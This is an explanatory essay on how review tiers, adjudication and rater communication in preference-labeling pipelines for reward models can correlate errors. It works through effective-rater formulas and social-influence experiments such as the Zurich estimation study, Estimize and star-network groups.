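# How review tiers, adjudication and rater communication spread one person's judgment through a labeling pool

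## How several judgments become one label, and why independence matters

Developers of large language models (the systems behind chatbots) hire people, known as raters or annotators, to read a prompt and two answers from a model and pick the better one. The record of that choice is a preference label. Developers use many such labels to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers, and then use the scores to guide the chatbot's training. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) describes the reward model in that last stage as a proxy whose score stands in for a person's verdict.

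Raters make mistakes and disagree, so developers add checks. Senior reviewers approve or correct labels. When raters disagree on an item, they discuss it or a third person decides, which is called adjudication. Groups hold calibration meetings, where they compare scores on shared examples so that everyone uses the scale the same way, and raters ask each other questions in chat. These practices let one person correct another, but they can also spread one person's mistakes or taste to many people's labels. Most of the measured evidence on how this happens comes from outside AI: laboratory experiments, breast screening, hospital record review, grant panels and conference peer review.

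### One pair of answers, from first label to reward model

Suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. Answer A gives the right figure in two sentences. Answer B is longer and friendlier, has a paragraph on storage containers, and gives a figure that is too high. (The pair is invented, and its route is a composite.)

The first rater likes thoroughness and picks B. A second rater, who cannot see that choice, picks A. They discuss it and still disagree, so the lead rater rules for B, reasoning that a fuller answer serves the user better. A reviewer opens the item, sees B already marked with a ruling attached, and approves it. On Thursday the lead brings the pair to the calibration meeting as an example of how to treat completeness, and thirty raters take note. The week after, someone asks in the chat channel about a similar pair, and a colleague replies that the fuller answer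 wins. The file that goes to the reward model has one line for the rice question, which records that B was preferred to A. It doesn't show that the raters disagreed or that a few hundred later labels were based on the same ruling.

Had the lead checked the figure, the same meeting and the same chat channel would have carried a correction to the same thirty people.

*Cheems* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline with many of these parts, built for Chinese-language preference data. The researchers employed 29 professional annotators. Two annotators judged each prompt without seeing each other's work and had to reach 90% agreement. They resolved differences through "alignment discussions", using the written guidelines. Disputes they couldn't resolve went to a data delivery team, then to a data operations team, then to the algorithm developers. The delivery team and then the operations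 team also each verified 30% of the annotated data. The human labels also influenced a much larger dataset, because the researchers trained a reward model on a small human-labeled set (37,618 comparisons in the published data) and used it to filter labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o on a set that holds 332,370.

Some developers avoid adjudication by discarding disputed items. *Omni-Reward* (2025) reports removing 15% of samples because the annotators reached no consensus, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) leaves out pairs on which the annotators' average preference is close to zero. This keeps an adjudicator's taste out of the data but also removes the close calls. Nobody outside the companies can say with confidence how common any of these arrangements is. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found that Google's Gemini reports give no figure for the volume of preference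 data and describe only in broad terms how Google prepared its annotators.

The final step turns labels into scores, usually by the Bradley-Terry rule, which dates from 1952 and remains in use in recent reward models such as *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025). Give answer A the score s(A) and answer B the score s(B). The probability that a person prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = s(A) − s(B)

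Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labels that raters gave as probable as possible. The usual form counts every label as a separate observation, so a label that a rater copied affects the scores as much as one that a rater thought through.

### Errors that cancel and errors that stay

Random errors vary from rater to rater and from item to item. One rater misreads a sentence and another clicks the wrong button, but across many labels these errors tend to cancel. Systematic errors lean the same way across items, so averaging doesn't remove them. If every rater in a pool overrates long answers, the average of a thousand ratings will be precise but still too high for long answers. Wen and colleagues found a mild bias of this kind. Their human annotators tended to favor the longer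 answer when the difference in length was moderate, and the shorter one when it was very large.

(For a matter of taste there may be no right answer to err from. "Error" then means the distance from whatever the developer set out to measure, for instance the average verdict of users who judge alone.)

Errors that raters share on a given item behave differently from slips, because they do not cancel when more raters look at that item. A correlation puts a number on this. Let σ² be the variance of one rater's error, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the errors of any two raters: 0 if one rater's mistake gives no clue to another's, 1 if they always err together. The mean of n raters then has the variance

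σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances in it. For n raters, that means n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Averaging divides the sum by n and its variance by n², so the variance of the average is σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). This reduces to σ²/n when ρ is zero. When ρ is above zero, hiring more raters shrinks only the (1 − ρ)/n term, and ρσ² remains however many raters the developer hires.

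Dividing n by the inflation factor gives the effective number of raters, meaning how many independent raters would produce an average as precise as the one at hand:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five raters whose errors correlate at 0.3 count as about 2.3 independent raters (5/2.2), and thirty count as about 3.1 (30/9.7). However many raters are added, the equivalent number never exceeds about 3.3 (1/0.3).

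| Raters per item | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Ceiling | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

The formula comes from survey sampling, and researchers have recently applied it to panels of AI models that grade other models' answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same ceiling of 1/ρ for these panels. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had already answered. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models counted as 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items; if their errors had been independent, that would have been expected less than once. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0%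 of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

These were machines, so we can't infer anything about people from the figure of 0.39. But none of the nine models saw another's answer, which shows that errors can correlate without communication. Human raters who share a guideline or a background will also share some mistakes, so a high ρ in a labeling pool doesn't prove that raters copied each other.

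High agreement doesn't prove a high ρ either, because two excellent raters will nearly always agree by both being right. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) makes this point about repeated machine judgments, noting that the calculation has to compare items with the same true answer, or an accurate judge's repeated judgments will look heavily correlated. That comparison is hard to make for preference labels, since the true answer is often what the developer is paying to find out. An agreement rate of 85% could come from careful raters or from raters who repeat their lead's judgments.

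### Why one rater follows another

Herding means that raters move toward a judgment because others hold it, rather than because of new evidence about the item. A rater who switches to A on hearing that the lead chose it is herding, but a rater who switches because a colleague pointed out a wrong figure for the rice, and who checked that figure first, is not. A laboratory experiment in Zurich tested whether seeing other people's estimates is enough to cause herding.

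The copying rate, written c, is the probability that a rater reports a visible label instead of their own judgment. Two raters who each pick the better answer 80% of the time agree on 68% of items when they work separately (both right on 64%, both wrong on 4%). If one of them sees the other's label and copies it half the time (c = 0.5), agreement rises to 84%. The pair looks more reliable, but each rater is still right 80% of the time. In this simple model, the correlation between their errors equals c. If four raters each copy the same first rater at that rate, the average correlation across all five is 0.35, and the five count as about 2.1 independent raters. A large share of the group's final judgment then comes from the first rater, and that share is called the rater's influence weight.

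Raters have decent reasons to copy someone else's judgment, the best being that the other person may know more. Suppose a lead rater is right 90% of the time and four others are right 80% of the time. Each of the four can raise their own accuracy to 90% by copying the lead on every item. But if all four do it, the majority vote is just the lead's vote, which is right 90% of the time. If all five judge independently, the majority is right about 96% of the time. Copying makes the majority vote less accurate even though it makes each follower more accurate, because the other raters no longer outvote the lead's mistakes.

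Copying the lead can also make the final label more accurate. If the four others are right only 60% of the time, the majority of five separate judgments is right about 79% of the time, and the developer would do better to let everyone copy the lead (or, more cheaply, to pay only the lead). Copying therefore harms the pool when the followers' own judgments would have added useful information, which varies by task and has to be tested.

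Raters also follow each other because disagreeing creates extra work, whoever is right. In the Cheems pipeline, raters who disagreed had to discuss it, and disagreements they couldn't resolve went up through as many as three teams. A rater who has a quota to meet and only mildly prefers A has an obvious reason to accept another rater's choice of B.

Finally, a project may tie a rater's pay or standing to agreement with a reference label, which makes predicting that label the best strategy. Hiding other people's answers does not fully remove this incentive, since a rater who has sat through enough calibration meetings can guess what the lead would choose. Wen and colleagues embedded items with agreed "ground truth" answers in their review tasks, which gives reviewers some reason to match the answer the teams had settled on. They argue, however, that their design discourages lazy approval,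 because a later stage can reject what an earlier one approved. That seems right about approving the first rater's label, but the reviewer still has a motive to predict what the next team will decide.

Quality control doesn't have to reward agreement. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a vendor program that removed more than 350 annotators for failing multiple quality or performance checks, including attention tests and audits of written justifications. A rater with unusual taste and a coherent reason could pass an attention test.

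### How many raters an item needs

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, is the best-known recent work on the number of raters. It appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026 and examines whether to spend a fixed budget of ratings on many items with few raters each or on few items with many. It covers evaluation (deciding which of two models is better), not the training of reward models. Pandita and colleagues fitted a simulator to datasets of human ratings for qualities such as toxicity and offensiveness. They then generated answers from a model A that matched the human raters and a model B that was slightly worse, and checked whether a statistical test could distinguish the two.

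The number of ratings needed, and how best to divide them among items, depended on the metric. In D3code, people in 21 countries rated 4,554 items for offensiveness. On this dataset, a comparison by majority vote needed 2,500 ratings and did best with two per item, while a comparison of the full spread of opinion needed only 1,000, with 140 per item. This may explain why an earlier study, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), advised spending the budget on more items instead of more ratings for each. Korn and Welty (2026) write in *Building better AI benchmarks* that the customary one to five raters per item are often too few, and that reliable results often take more than ten.

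The simulation assumes that raters are independent. For each item, the simulator fixes a set of probabilities, say 70% "offensive" and 30% "not offensive", and draws every rater's answer separately from them, so no simulated rater is influenced by another. If raters in the original data copied one another, items would also look more unanimous than opinion really is, and the fitted probabilities would reproduce that false unanimity. The study reports that it did not explore different noise models, and copying would be one.

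In a follow-up from May, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) relaxed a different assumption. They pointed out that earlier work had treated one person's ratings on different items as unrelated, although a harsh rater is harsh across items. When they modeled the toxicity data in batches, with the same raters on all the items in a batch, the number of ratings needed for a reliable majority-vote comparison rose from 500 to 2,500. They still drew the raters independently of each other, so the model doesn't include influence between raters.

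Dependence of that kind can only increase the number of judgments needed, so Lee (2026) treats his estimates in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* as best cases. He calculates that detecting a 56-to-44 preference between two models takes about 731 independent judgments. If five raters judge each pair and their errors correlate at 0.3, the variance is 2.2 times as large, and the same test needs about 1,600 judgments. Correlation is a bigger problem for the advice to use more than ten raters. At 0.3, it takes 21 raters on an item to match three independent raters, and no number of correlated raters can match ten independent ones.

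## The Zurich estimation experiment: seeing other people's answers

In the studies of how many judgments an item needs, the simulated raters never see each other's answers. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, showed real people each other's answers and measured the effect. They recruited 144 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, and ran 12 sessions of 12 students each. Each student sat in a separate cubicle, typed estimates into a computer and could not talk to the others.

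The six questions asked for figures from Swiss geography and crime statistics, such as the length of the border with Italy or the number of murders registered in 2006. Lorenz and colleagues wanted questions on which students would have some idea without knowing the answer. They succeeded, since a student's five guesses all fell within 10% of the truth in only 13 of 864 runs.

Students answered each question five times. On two questions in each session, they saw only their own last estimate between rounds, as a control. On two others, they saw the average of all 12 estimates from the previous round. On the remaining two, they saw everyone's estimates as 12 lines on a chart, with the latest figures beside it. The researchers varied which questions fell under which condition, so each condition had 24 groups, four per question.

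Students earned 1.40 Swiss francs for an estimate within 10% of the truth, 0.70 for one within 20%, and 0.35 for one within 40%. They were paid for all five rounds and learned the true answer only after the fifth. Nobody earned anything for agreeing with the others or for beating them. The groups also had no leader and no discussion, so the influence was much milder than in a calibration meeting.

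### How everyone can improve while the group stands still

Lorenz and colleagues analyzed the results with an identity known as the diversity prediction theorem:

collective error = average individual error − diversity

Collective error is the squared distance between the group's average estimate and the truth. Average individual error is the squared distance between each person's estimate and the truth, averaged over the group. Diversity is the variance of the estimates, which is each estimate's squared distance from the group's average, averaged over the group.

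Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 70, 100 and 160. Their average is 110, so the collective error is 10², or 100. Their individual squared errors are 900, 0 and 3,600, which average 1,500. Their distances from the average guess are 40, 10 and 50, and the squares of these distances average 1,400. Subtracting 1,400 from 1,500 gives the collective error of 100.

Now show all three people the average and let each of them move toward it.

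| | Estimates | Average individual error | Diversity | Collective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 70, 100, 160 | 1,500 | 1,400 | 100 |
| Halfway to the average | 90, 105, 135 | 450 | 350 | 100 |
| Four-fifths of the way | 102, 108, 120 | 156 | 56 | 100 |

The average individual error falls by about 90%, but the group's average stays at 110 because nobody added new information. In the last row the truth also lies below all three guesses, and someone who saw only that row would look for it between 102 and 120.

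The identity holds for any set of numbers. The difference between a person's estimate and the truth is the estimate's difference from the group's average plus the average's difference from the truth. Squaring that sum and averaging it over the group eliminates the cross term, because differences from an average add up to zero.

### What the students did over five rounds

The ordinary average turned out to be a poor summary of the students' guesses. Most guesses were too low and a few were enormous. The geometric mean, which comes from averaging the logarithms of the guesses, gives those few much less weight. This is how the two compared on the first estimates:

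| Question | True value | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss population density (per km²) | 184 | 132 | 2,644 |
| Border with Italy (km) | 734 | 338 | 1,959 |
| New inhabitants of Zurich, 2006 | 10,067 | 8,178 | 26,773 |
| Murders, 2006 | 198 | 174 | 838 |
| Rapes, 2006 | 639 | 285 | 1,017 |
| Assaults, 2006 | 9,272 | 6,039 | 135,051 |

The arithmetic mean was closer to the truth than individual first estimates in 21.3% of cases. On the logarithmic scale, where the average corresponds to the geometric mean, the figure was 77.1%. The first estimates therefore showed no wisdom-of-crowds effect by the usual average, and Lorenz and colleagues analyzed error and diversity on logarithms, which suit guesses that miss by orders of magnitude. But the students in the average condition had seen the arithmetic mean, which the researchers chose because people understand it.

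In both conditions with information the estimates converged and diversity fell sharply, while in the control condition it barely changed. Collective error fell only slightly, most of all where students saw the average, and some of the significance tests supported that fall. Lorenz and colleagues explain that the geometric mean of the guesses was too low on all six questions and the arithmetic mean, which students were shown, was too high, so students who moved toward it raised the group's estimates toward the truth. "Less diversity without a gain in accuracy" is a fair summary only if one sets aside this small gain.

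The researchers also measured how central the truth was among a group's 12 estimates. A group scored 6 if the truth lay between its two middle estimates and 0 if it lay outside all of them. Over rounds two to five, groups that received information scored about one point lower than control groups, and the difference was larger when students saw only the average. That condition also had the clearest fall in collective error. Both can happen because a group's collective estimate can move slightly closer to the truth while its individual estimates bunch so tightly that the truth ends up near the edge of their range.

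Students rated their certainty from 1 to 6 after the first and fifth estimates, without seeing each other's ratings. Those who had seen other people's estimates gained significantly more confidence than those who had not. Estimates lost less diversity, and the true answer moved less toward the edge of their range, on easier questions and among students who were surer of their answers.

First estimates, made before students saw anyone else's answers, seemed more diverse in the control condition, mainly on the crime questions. Lorenz and colleagues suspect that students who expected others to see their guesses made safer ones. If they are right, a rater who knows the lead will read a label may adjust it without seeing the lead's choice.

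### The objection that the students did better

Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, went back to the data and pointed out that seeing other people's estimates made individual estimates more accurate. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, agreed and added that this follows from the identity, since average individual error has to fall if collective error stays the same and diversity falls. They were worried about an outsider who consults a confident team and assumes the truth lies somewhere in the middle of its answers.

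Both sides are right, and which one matters depends on how someone will use the guesses. A student who has to act on a single guess benefits from seeing the other eleven. Someone who plans to average all twelve gains little and loses the spread that would have shown how unsure the group was. The same is true for a developer who collects several labels per item to combine them.

People paid for accuracy still have a reason to conform, because moving toward the average is a sensible way to earn more. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (2019) reports an experiment that varied the pay rule. Participants who were paid for their own accuracy converged on the group mean, and the group's accuracy suffered. When pay depended on the group's performance, diversity and group accuracy both rose. A labeling project that pays each rater for individual accuracy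 may encourage copying even if it never directly rewards agreement.

### Where the group starts

Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2012), in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds*, consider the question of whether influence helps or harms to be badly posed. (Schweitzer also worked on the Zurich experiment.) They simulated 100 people, each pulled toward both the group's arithmetic mean and their own first guess. Apart from random noise, each opinion settles at a weighted average of the two. Equal pulls produce the "halfway" row of the three-person table.

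Under this rule the arithmetic mean does not change, but the geometric mean rises, because in a skewed group it starts below the arithmetic mean and moves toward it as people converge. In the three-person example, the geometric mean rises from about 104 to 108 and then to 110. This makes the group less accurate by the measure used in Zurich if the true value is 100, but more accurate if it is 110.

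Mavrodiev and colleagues ran the simulation with the same initial diversity and three different true values. When the group started far below the true value, influence reduced the collective error at almost every strength they tried. When it started slightly above, any influence increased the error. When it started slightly below, moderate influence reduced the error, but strong influence moved the group's estimate past the true value.

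This fits the small gain in Zurich, where the geometric mean was too low on every question. (Mavrodiev and colleagues say collective error rose in that experiment, but the original article reports a slight fall.) It also shows how much the Zurich result depends on six questions that students tended to get wrong in the same direction. However, the model has a large gap because it applies the same pull to people who know the answer as to people who are guessing, so knowledge never spreads through the group.

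A reanalysis of four other experiments, with 2,885 participants in all, supports the general point. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) found that whether a group improved after exchanging views depended heavily on the combination of how skewed its first estimates were and how much a few central individuals dominated the exchange. A developer could use this to decide when raters should confer, but would first need to collect their independent answers.

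### Earnings forecasts on a website

In Zurich the group's accuracy held roughly steady, but Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, found a case where a group's accuracy got worse. They studied Estimize, a website where professional analysts, students and others forecast companies' quarterly earnings per share. Before making a forecast, users could open a page with the current average and everyone else's forecasts, and the site logged who had opened it.

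From March 2012 to March 2015, individual forecasts were more accurate when the forecaster had looked at the page. But when Da and Huang split the forecasts for each earnings announcement by whether the forecaster had looked, the group that hadn't looked had the more accurate average 59% of the time. Using the same identity as Lorenz and colleagues, they found that the loss of diversity outweighed the gain in individual accuracy. Errors in early forecasts were also more likely to remain in the final average when later users had looked.

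But people chose whether to look, and those with little information of their own may have looked more often. Da and Huang therefore ran a randomized experiment with the site in 2015. For randomly selected stocks, the site hid other users' forecasts from some users until they had made their own, though they could still see the average forecast from Wall Street analysts. Da and Huang matched each of these blind forecasts with one made within 24 hours by another user who could see everything. The blind forecasts were slightly less accurate individually, but their average was closer to the actual earnings for 62 of 103 announcements. If the two methods were equally good, a lead that large would occur about one time in forty.

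In a pilot with 13 stocks, the same people made a blind forecast, then saw the others' forecasts and could revise their own. The average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for 10 stocks, less accurate for 2 and tied for 1, but most of the margins were tiny. Its advantage on the 10 stocks added up to 3.2 cents per share, and so did its disadvantage on the other 2, nearly all of which came from the pharmaceutical company Gilead. Blind forecasting therefore did not reduce the average size of the error in the pilot.

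Estimize nevertheless began hiding other people's estimates in November 2015. Over the following year, its average forecast beat Wall Street's 64% of the time, up from 57% for the same stocks before the experiment. Other changes may have contributed to this before-and-after difference, but it is in the same direction as the randomized trial's result. Together they are good evidence that hiding other people's answers can help modestly in real work.

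### Answering one after another

A rater who picks between two answers can't move slightly toward the average. Frey and van de Rijt (2021), in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, tested this kind of choice. People in groups of about a dozen took turns answering questions such as which of two shapes was larger or which painting was a Van Gogh. Only some groups could see how many earlier members had chosen each option.

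On the 25 questions that most people answered correctly alone, seeing the vote count made individual votes more accurate but majorities less accurate. Across eight sessions, Frey and van de Rijt found that the majority was right 160 times out of 200 in groups that saw the count and 179 times out of 200 in groups that did not.

In *How Social Influence Shapes Collective Intelligence in Binary Choices*, Yang and Grenier use a small example to show how more individuals can be right while fewer majorities are. Three groups of three people each have two members who would be right on their own. When everyone answers independently, six of the nine people are right and so are all three majorities. Then they answer in turn. In two groups, someone who is right speaks first, and the member who would have been wrong adopts the right answer. In the last group, the person who is wrong speaks first and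 persuades one of the others. Seven of the nine people are now right, but only two of the three majorities are, because the extra correct answers went to groups that already had a correct majority.

Some questions fooled most people. Napoleon was exiled to Elba in 1814, but 57% of those answering alone chose Saint Helena. On questions like this, the majority of an independent group is usually wrong, and a larger group is more likely to get it wrong. In an online version with groups of 100, independent groups reached a correct majority on only 9% of such questions, compared with 30% for groups that could see earlier votes. A few correct early votes could lead later voters to the right answer. Seeing earlier votes did not help smaller online groups.

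In the online experiment, Frey and van de Rijt also found that long sequences of voters eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions, but wrong majorities perpetuated themselves on difficult ones.

Letting everyone answer before anyone sees a count can reverse the result. Yang and Grenier discuss a 2022 experiment by Becker and colleagues in which people first answered independently and then revised. There, influence improved groups that were mostly right to begin with and damaged groups that were mostly wrong. To reconcile this with Frey and van de Rijt, Yang and Grenier model the chance that a person chooses correctly as

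P(correct) = (1 − w) × I + w × S(x)

where I is the person's accuracy alone, x is the share of others they see choosing the correct answer, and w is the weight they give to those others. The function S exaggerates majorities. In the version that Yang and Grenier use, a visible majority of 60% draws someone who relies entirely on others with a probability of 69%. When people answer in turn, the first answer can tip everything that follows. When they all answer first, a large part of the group has to be wrong before the rest will follow it into error. The model reproduces both experiments, although Yang and Grenier set the strength of influence separately for each, which makes the match less impressive than a prediction would be.

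### Two answers and no answer key

Raters choosing between answer A and answer B can't be wrong by a factor of ten, so the problem with arithmetic and geometric means disappears. The identity still applies. If a vote for A counts as 1 and a vote for B as 0, and four of five raters pick A, the diversity is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. If A is the better answer, the average individual error is 0.2 and the collective error is 0.04. If B is better, they are 0.8 and 0.64.

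Now the fifth rater sees the others' votes and switches to A, so diversity drops to zero. The collective error also drops to zero if A is better, but rises to 1 if B is better. Diversity falls by the same amount in both cases, and it is the only one of the three quantities that a developer can calculate without knowing the right answer. Lorenz and colleagues could look up the number of murders in Switzerland, but many preference labels have no recorded answer to check against, so a developer can't tell from a rise in agreement after a calibration meeting whether the labels improved.

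Convergence would also change what a reward model learns. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, if 60% of independent raters prefer A, the implied lead for A is about 0.4 points. If herding raises that share to 90%, the implied lead is 2.2 points, and the reward model learns a strong preference where the raters had a mild one. This follows from the formula, and none of these experiments trained a reward model to test it.

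Lorenz and colleagues conjecture that herding is stronger on matters of opinion than on matters of fact. They cite an earlier experiment on a music site, in which showing download counts could turn almost any song of average quality into a hit. The same seems plausible for preference labels. A rater who knows how long cooked rice keeps has a reason to disagree with four colleagues, but one who slightly prefers the shorter answer has much less reason to. Such close calls probably most resemble Frey and van de Rijt's difficult questions, which were the ones on which early mistakes persisted.

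A reviewer who opens an item that already has a label is answering in sequence, unlike the two annotators in the Cheems pipeline, who judged each prompt before seeing each other's work. The Estimize pilot suggests a way to keep both the independent judgment and the chance of correction. The reviewer records a choice, sees the earlier label, and may then revise. The developer could count, without an answer key, how often reviewers switch toward the label they have just seen. The count would include reviewers who had noticed a real mistake of their own, so it would set an upper limit on copying at that step.

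## The network experiment: when everyone sees the same person

In Zurich every student's guess was equally visible to the others, but in a labeling pool one person's answers may be far more visible than anyone else's. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) tested the effect of this difference in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*. Groups in which everyone had the same number of contacts became more accurate. Groups with one very visible member followed that member, sometimes toward the truth and sometimes away from it.

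### Forty people connected in two ways

Becker and colleagues recruited 1,360 people online and put them in groups of 40. Participants looked at pictures and estimated a number, such as the calories in a meal, the candies in a jar or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. They first answered alone, then twice saw the average answer of their contacts and could revise their own. They had a minute for each answer and knew only that more accurate answers earned more money.

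In 13 groups, each person had four contacts. In another 13, the researchers made one randomly chosen person the only contact of the other 39, forming a star network. Those 39 saw only the central person's estimate, while the central person saw the average of all 39. The researchers didn't tell participants how the network was structured, so the 39 didn't know that the number on their screen came from one person. Eight control groups revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

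This is how far each kind of group's average was from the truth, measured in standard deviations of the first answers:

| Group | First answers | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Four contacts each | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Star, center on the truth's side of the group's average | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Star, center on the other side | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Control | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The error fell in 12 of the 13 groups where each person had four contacts. It barely changed in the control groups, so a second look at the picture doesn't explain the improvement. The star groups showed no reliable change overall, because their gains and losses offset each other. The central person's first answer was on the same side of the average as the truth on 30 questions and on the opposite side on 27, about what one would expect by chance.

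A center can help the group without being accurate. Becker's (2018) dissertation, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, gives the example of a group whose average is 90 when the truth is 100. A center who guesses 105 pulls the group toward the truth, and so does one who guesses 120, even though 120 is further off than the group's average. A center who guesses 70 pulls the group away from the truth. If people move toward the number they see, the split between the two kinds of star follows almost by arithmetic. The correlation of 0.92 between the change in the group's average and the gap between that average and the center's first answer is more informative, because it shows how closely the groups followed the center.

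### Why the groups of equals improved

The average in the groups of equals improved because accurate people moved less toward their contacts than inaccurate people did. If everyone had moved at the same rate, the average should have stayed about where it was. Becker and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25 between the size of a person's error and the size of their revision, even after allowing for how far the person was from their contacts' average. The average improved more in groups where this tendency was stronger.

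In the star networks, the same tendency had no significant effect on the group's accuracy. Accurate people at the edge could stick to their answers, but only the person at the center saw those answers, and only as part of an average of 39.

Becker and colleagues use simulations based on the Zurich data to argue that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect this kind of improvement. That is plausible, since collective error fell slightly there too.

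### The averaging model

The experiment builds on a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. Each person repeatedly replaces their estimate with a weighted average of the estimates they can see, including their own. If tᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to person j's estimate xⱼ, then

new xᵢ = tᵢ₁x₁ + tᵢ₂x₂ + … + tᵢₙxₙ

and each person's weights add up to one.

Suppose a lead scores an answer 9 out of 10 and two raters score it 5 and 4, so the average is 6. Each rater sees only the lead's score and moves halfway toward it, while the lead moves halfway toward the raters' average. After one round the lead is at 6.75 and the raters are at 7 and 6.5. Further rounds bring all three to 6.75, which is 0.5 × 9 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.25 × 4.

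The final consensus always has this form, as long as everyone's opinion can reach everyone else, directly or through others, and people keep some weight on their own estimates:

consensus = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The x's are the first estimates, and the w's are the influence weights, which add up to one. The weights depend on who listens to whom and how much, not on the first estimates. In the example, the lead's weight is 0.5.

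If all three had given every score a weight of one third, they would have agreed on 6, the original average. The average stays the same whenever the weights each person receives, including from themselves, add up to one, because each old estimate then counts once in the new total.

In a star where everyone gives the same weight to their own estimate, the center's influence weight approaches one half as people keep revising, however large the group is. The groups in the experiment revised only twice, too few times to reach that limit. Becker and colleagues calculated that participants gave their own answer an average weight of 0.63 in the first revision and 0.74 in the second. These averages exclude the participants, fewer than one in five, who moved away from the number they saw or went past it. If everyone in a star had used exactly these weights, the center's influence weight would have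 been about 0.44.

A lead who gives little weight to the raters' views has more influence. If each rater gives the lead's view a weight of 0.4 and the lead gives the raters' views a combined weight of 0.1, the lead's influence weight is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 0.8. If the lead never changes their view, everyone eventually adopts the lead's first judgment.

### What a heavy influence weight costs

Suppose the first estimates have independent errors, each with variance σ². Multiplying an error by w multiplies its variance by w², and the variances of independent errors add up. The consensus therefore has the error variance

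σ² × (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

With equal weights this is σ²/n. The effective number of raters is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights.

If one lead in a pool of 30 raters has a weight of 0.3, the other 29 share the remaining 0.7, or about 0.024 each. The squared weights add up to 0.09 + 0.017, or 0.107, so the 30 raters count as about 9.4 equally weighted raters. If the lead's weight is 0.5, the squared weights add up to 0.259 and the 30 count as about 3.9.

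| Lead's influence weight | Effective number with 30 raters | Ceiling with unlimited raters |
|---|---|---|
| 1/30 (equal) | 30 | Not applicable |
| 0.1 | 26.4 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 9.4 | 11.1 |
| 0.5 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

A lead with a weight of 0.1 has about three times as much influence as anyone else but makes the group only slightly less accurate. At a weight of 0.5, hiring more raters barely helps. Golub and Jackson (2010) proved a more general result in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*. As a society grows, its members' opinions approach the truth if and only if the most influential person's share of the influence shrinks toward zero.

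These figures assume that the lead is as error-prone as the other raters. A more accurate lead may deserve more weight, and *How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks* (2022) shows that influence improves a group if the more accurate members hold more of it. But with 30 raters, giving the lead a weight of 0.3 produces a more precise consensus than equal weights only if the lead's typical error is less than about 42% of the others'. For a weight of 0.5, it has to be less than about 31%.

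The formula also leaves out systematic error, such as a lead's steady overrating of long answers.

### Converging on the mean or on one person

The spread of answers fell by 43% in the groups of equals and by 42% in the stars, so someone who measured only agreement couldn't have told the two kinds of network apart.

When 30 raters converge on their mean, the shared answer weights all 30 first judgments equally, so it is still as precise as the average of 30 independent raters. If they converge on one person instead, the shared answer contains mostly that person's first judgment and little from the other 29.

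A developer could distinguish the two without an answer key by recording everyone's judgments before a calibration meeting, then looking at the items on which the lead disagreed with most of the raters. If the labels on those items move toward the lead's, either the group is converging on a person or the lead has given the raters good reasons. On items where the lead agreed with the majority from the start, both kinds of convergence look the same.

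### Later experiments, and choices between two answers

Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls the concentration of influence in a network the key property governing the wisdom of the crowd. In their reanalysis, Almaatouq and colleagues found that concentrated influence gave smaller errors when the first estimates included a few enormous ones, so they reject the claim that spreading influence evenly is always better. A few enormous guesses can distort a plain average, but a person picked at random is unlikely to have made one of them. This advantage mostly disappears for preference labels, which leave no room for enormous errors.

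Questions with only two options create a different problem, because seeing other people's answers can enlarge a wrong majority. *The Crowd Classification Problem* (Becker, Guilbeault and Smith, 2021) reports the experiment that Yang and Grenier discuss alongside Frey and van de Rijt's. In 60 trials, groups of 20 people answered questions such as whether more or less than 60% of Americans think that science and technology improve our lives. They then saw each other's answers and could change their own. The share of correct answers rose by an average of 9.3 percentage points in groups that started with a correct majority and fell by an average of 6.3 points in groups that started with a wrong one. In one group, a 53% majority for the wrong answer grew to 74%.

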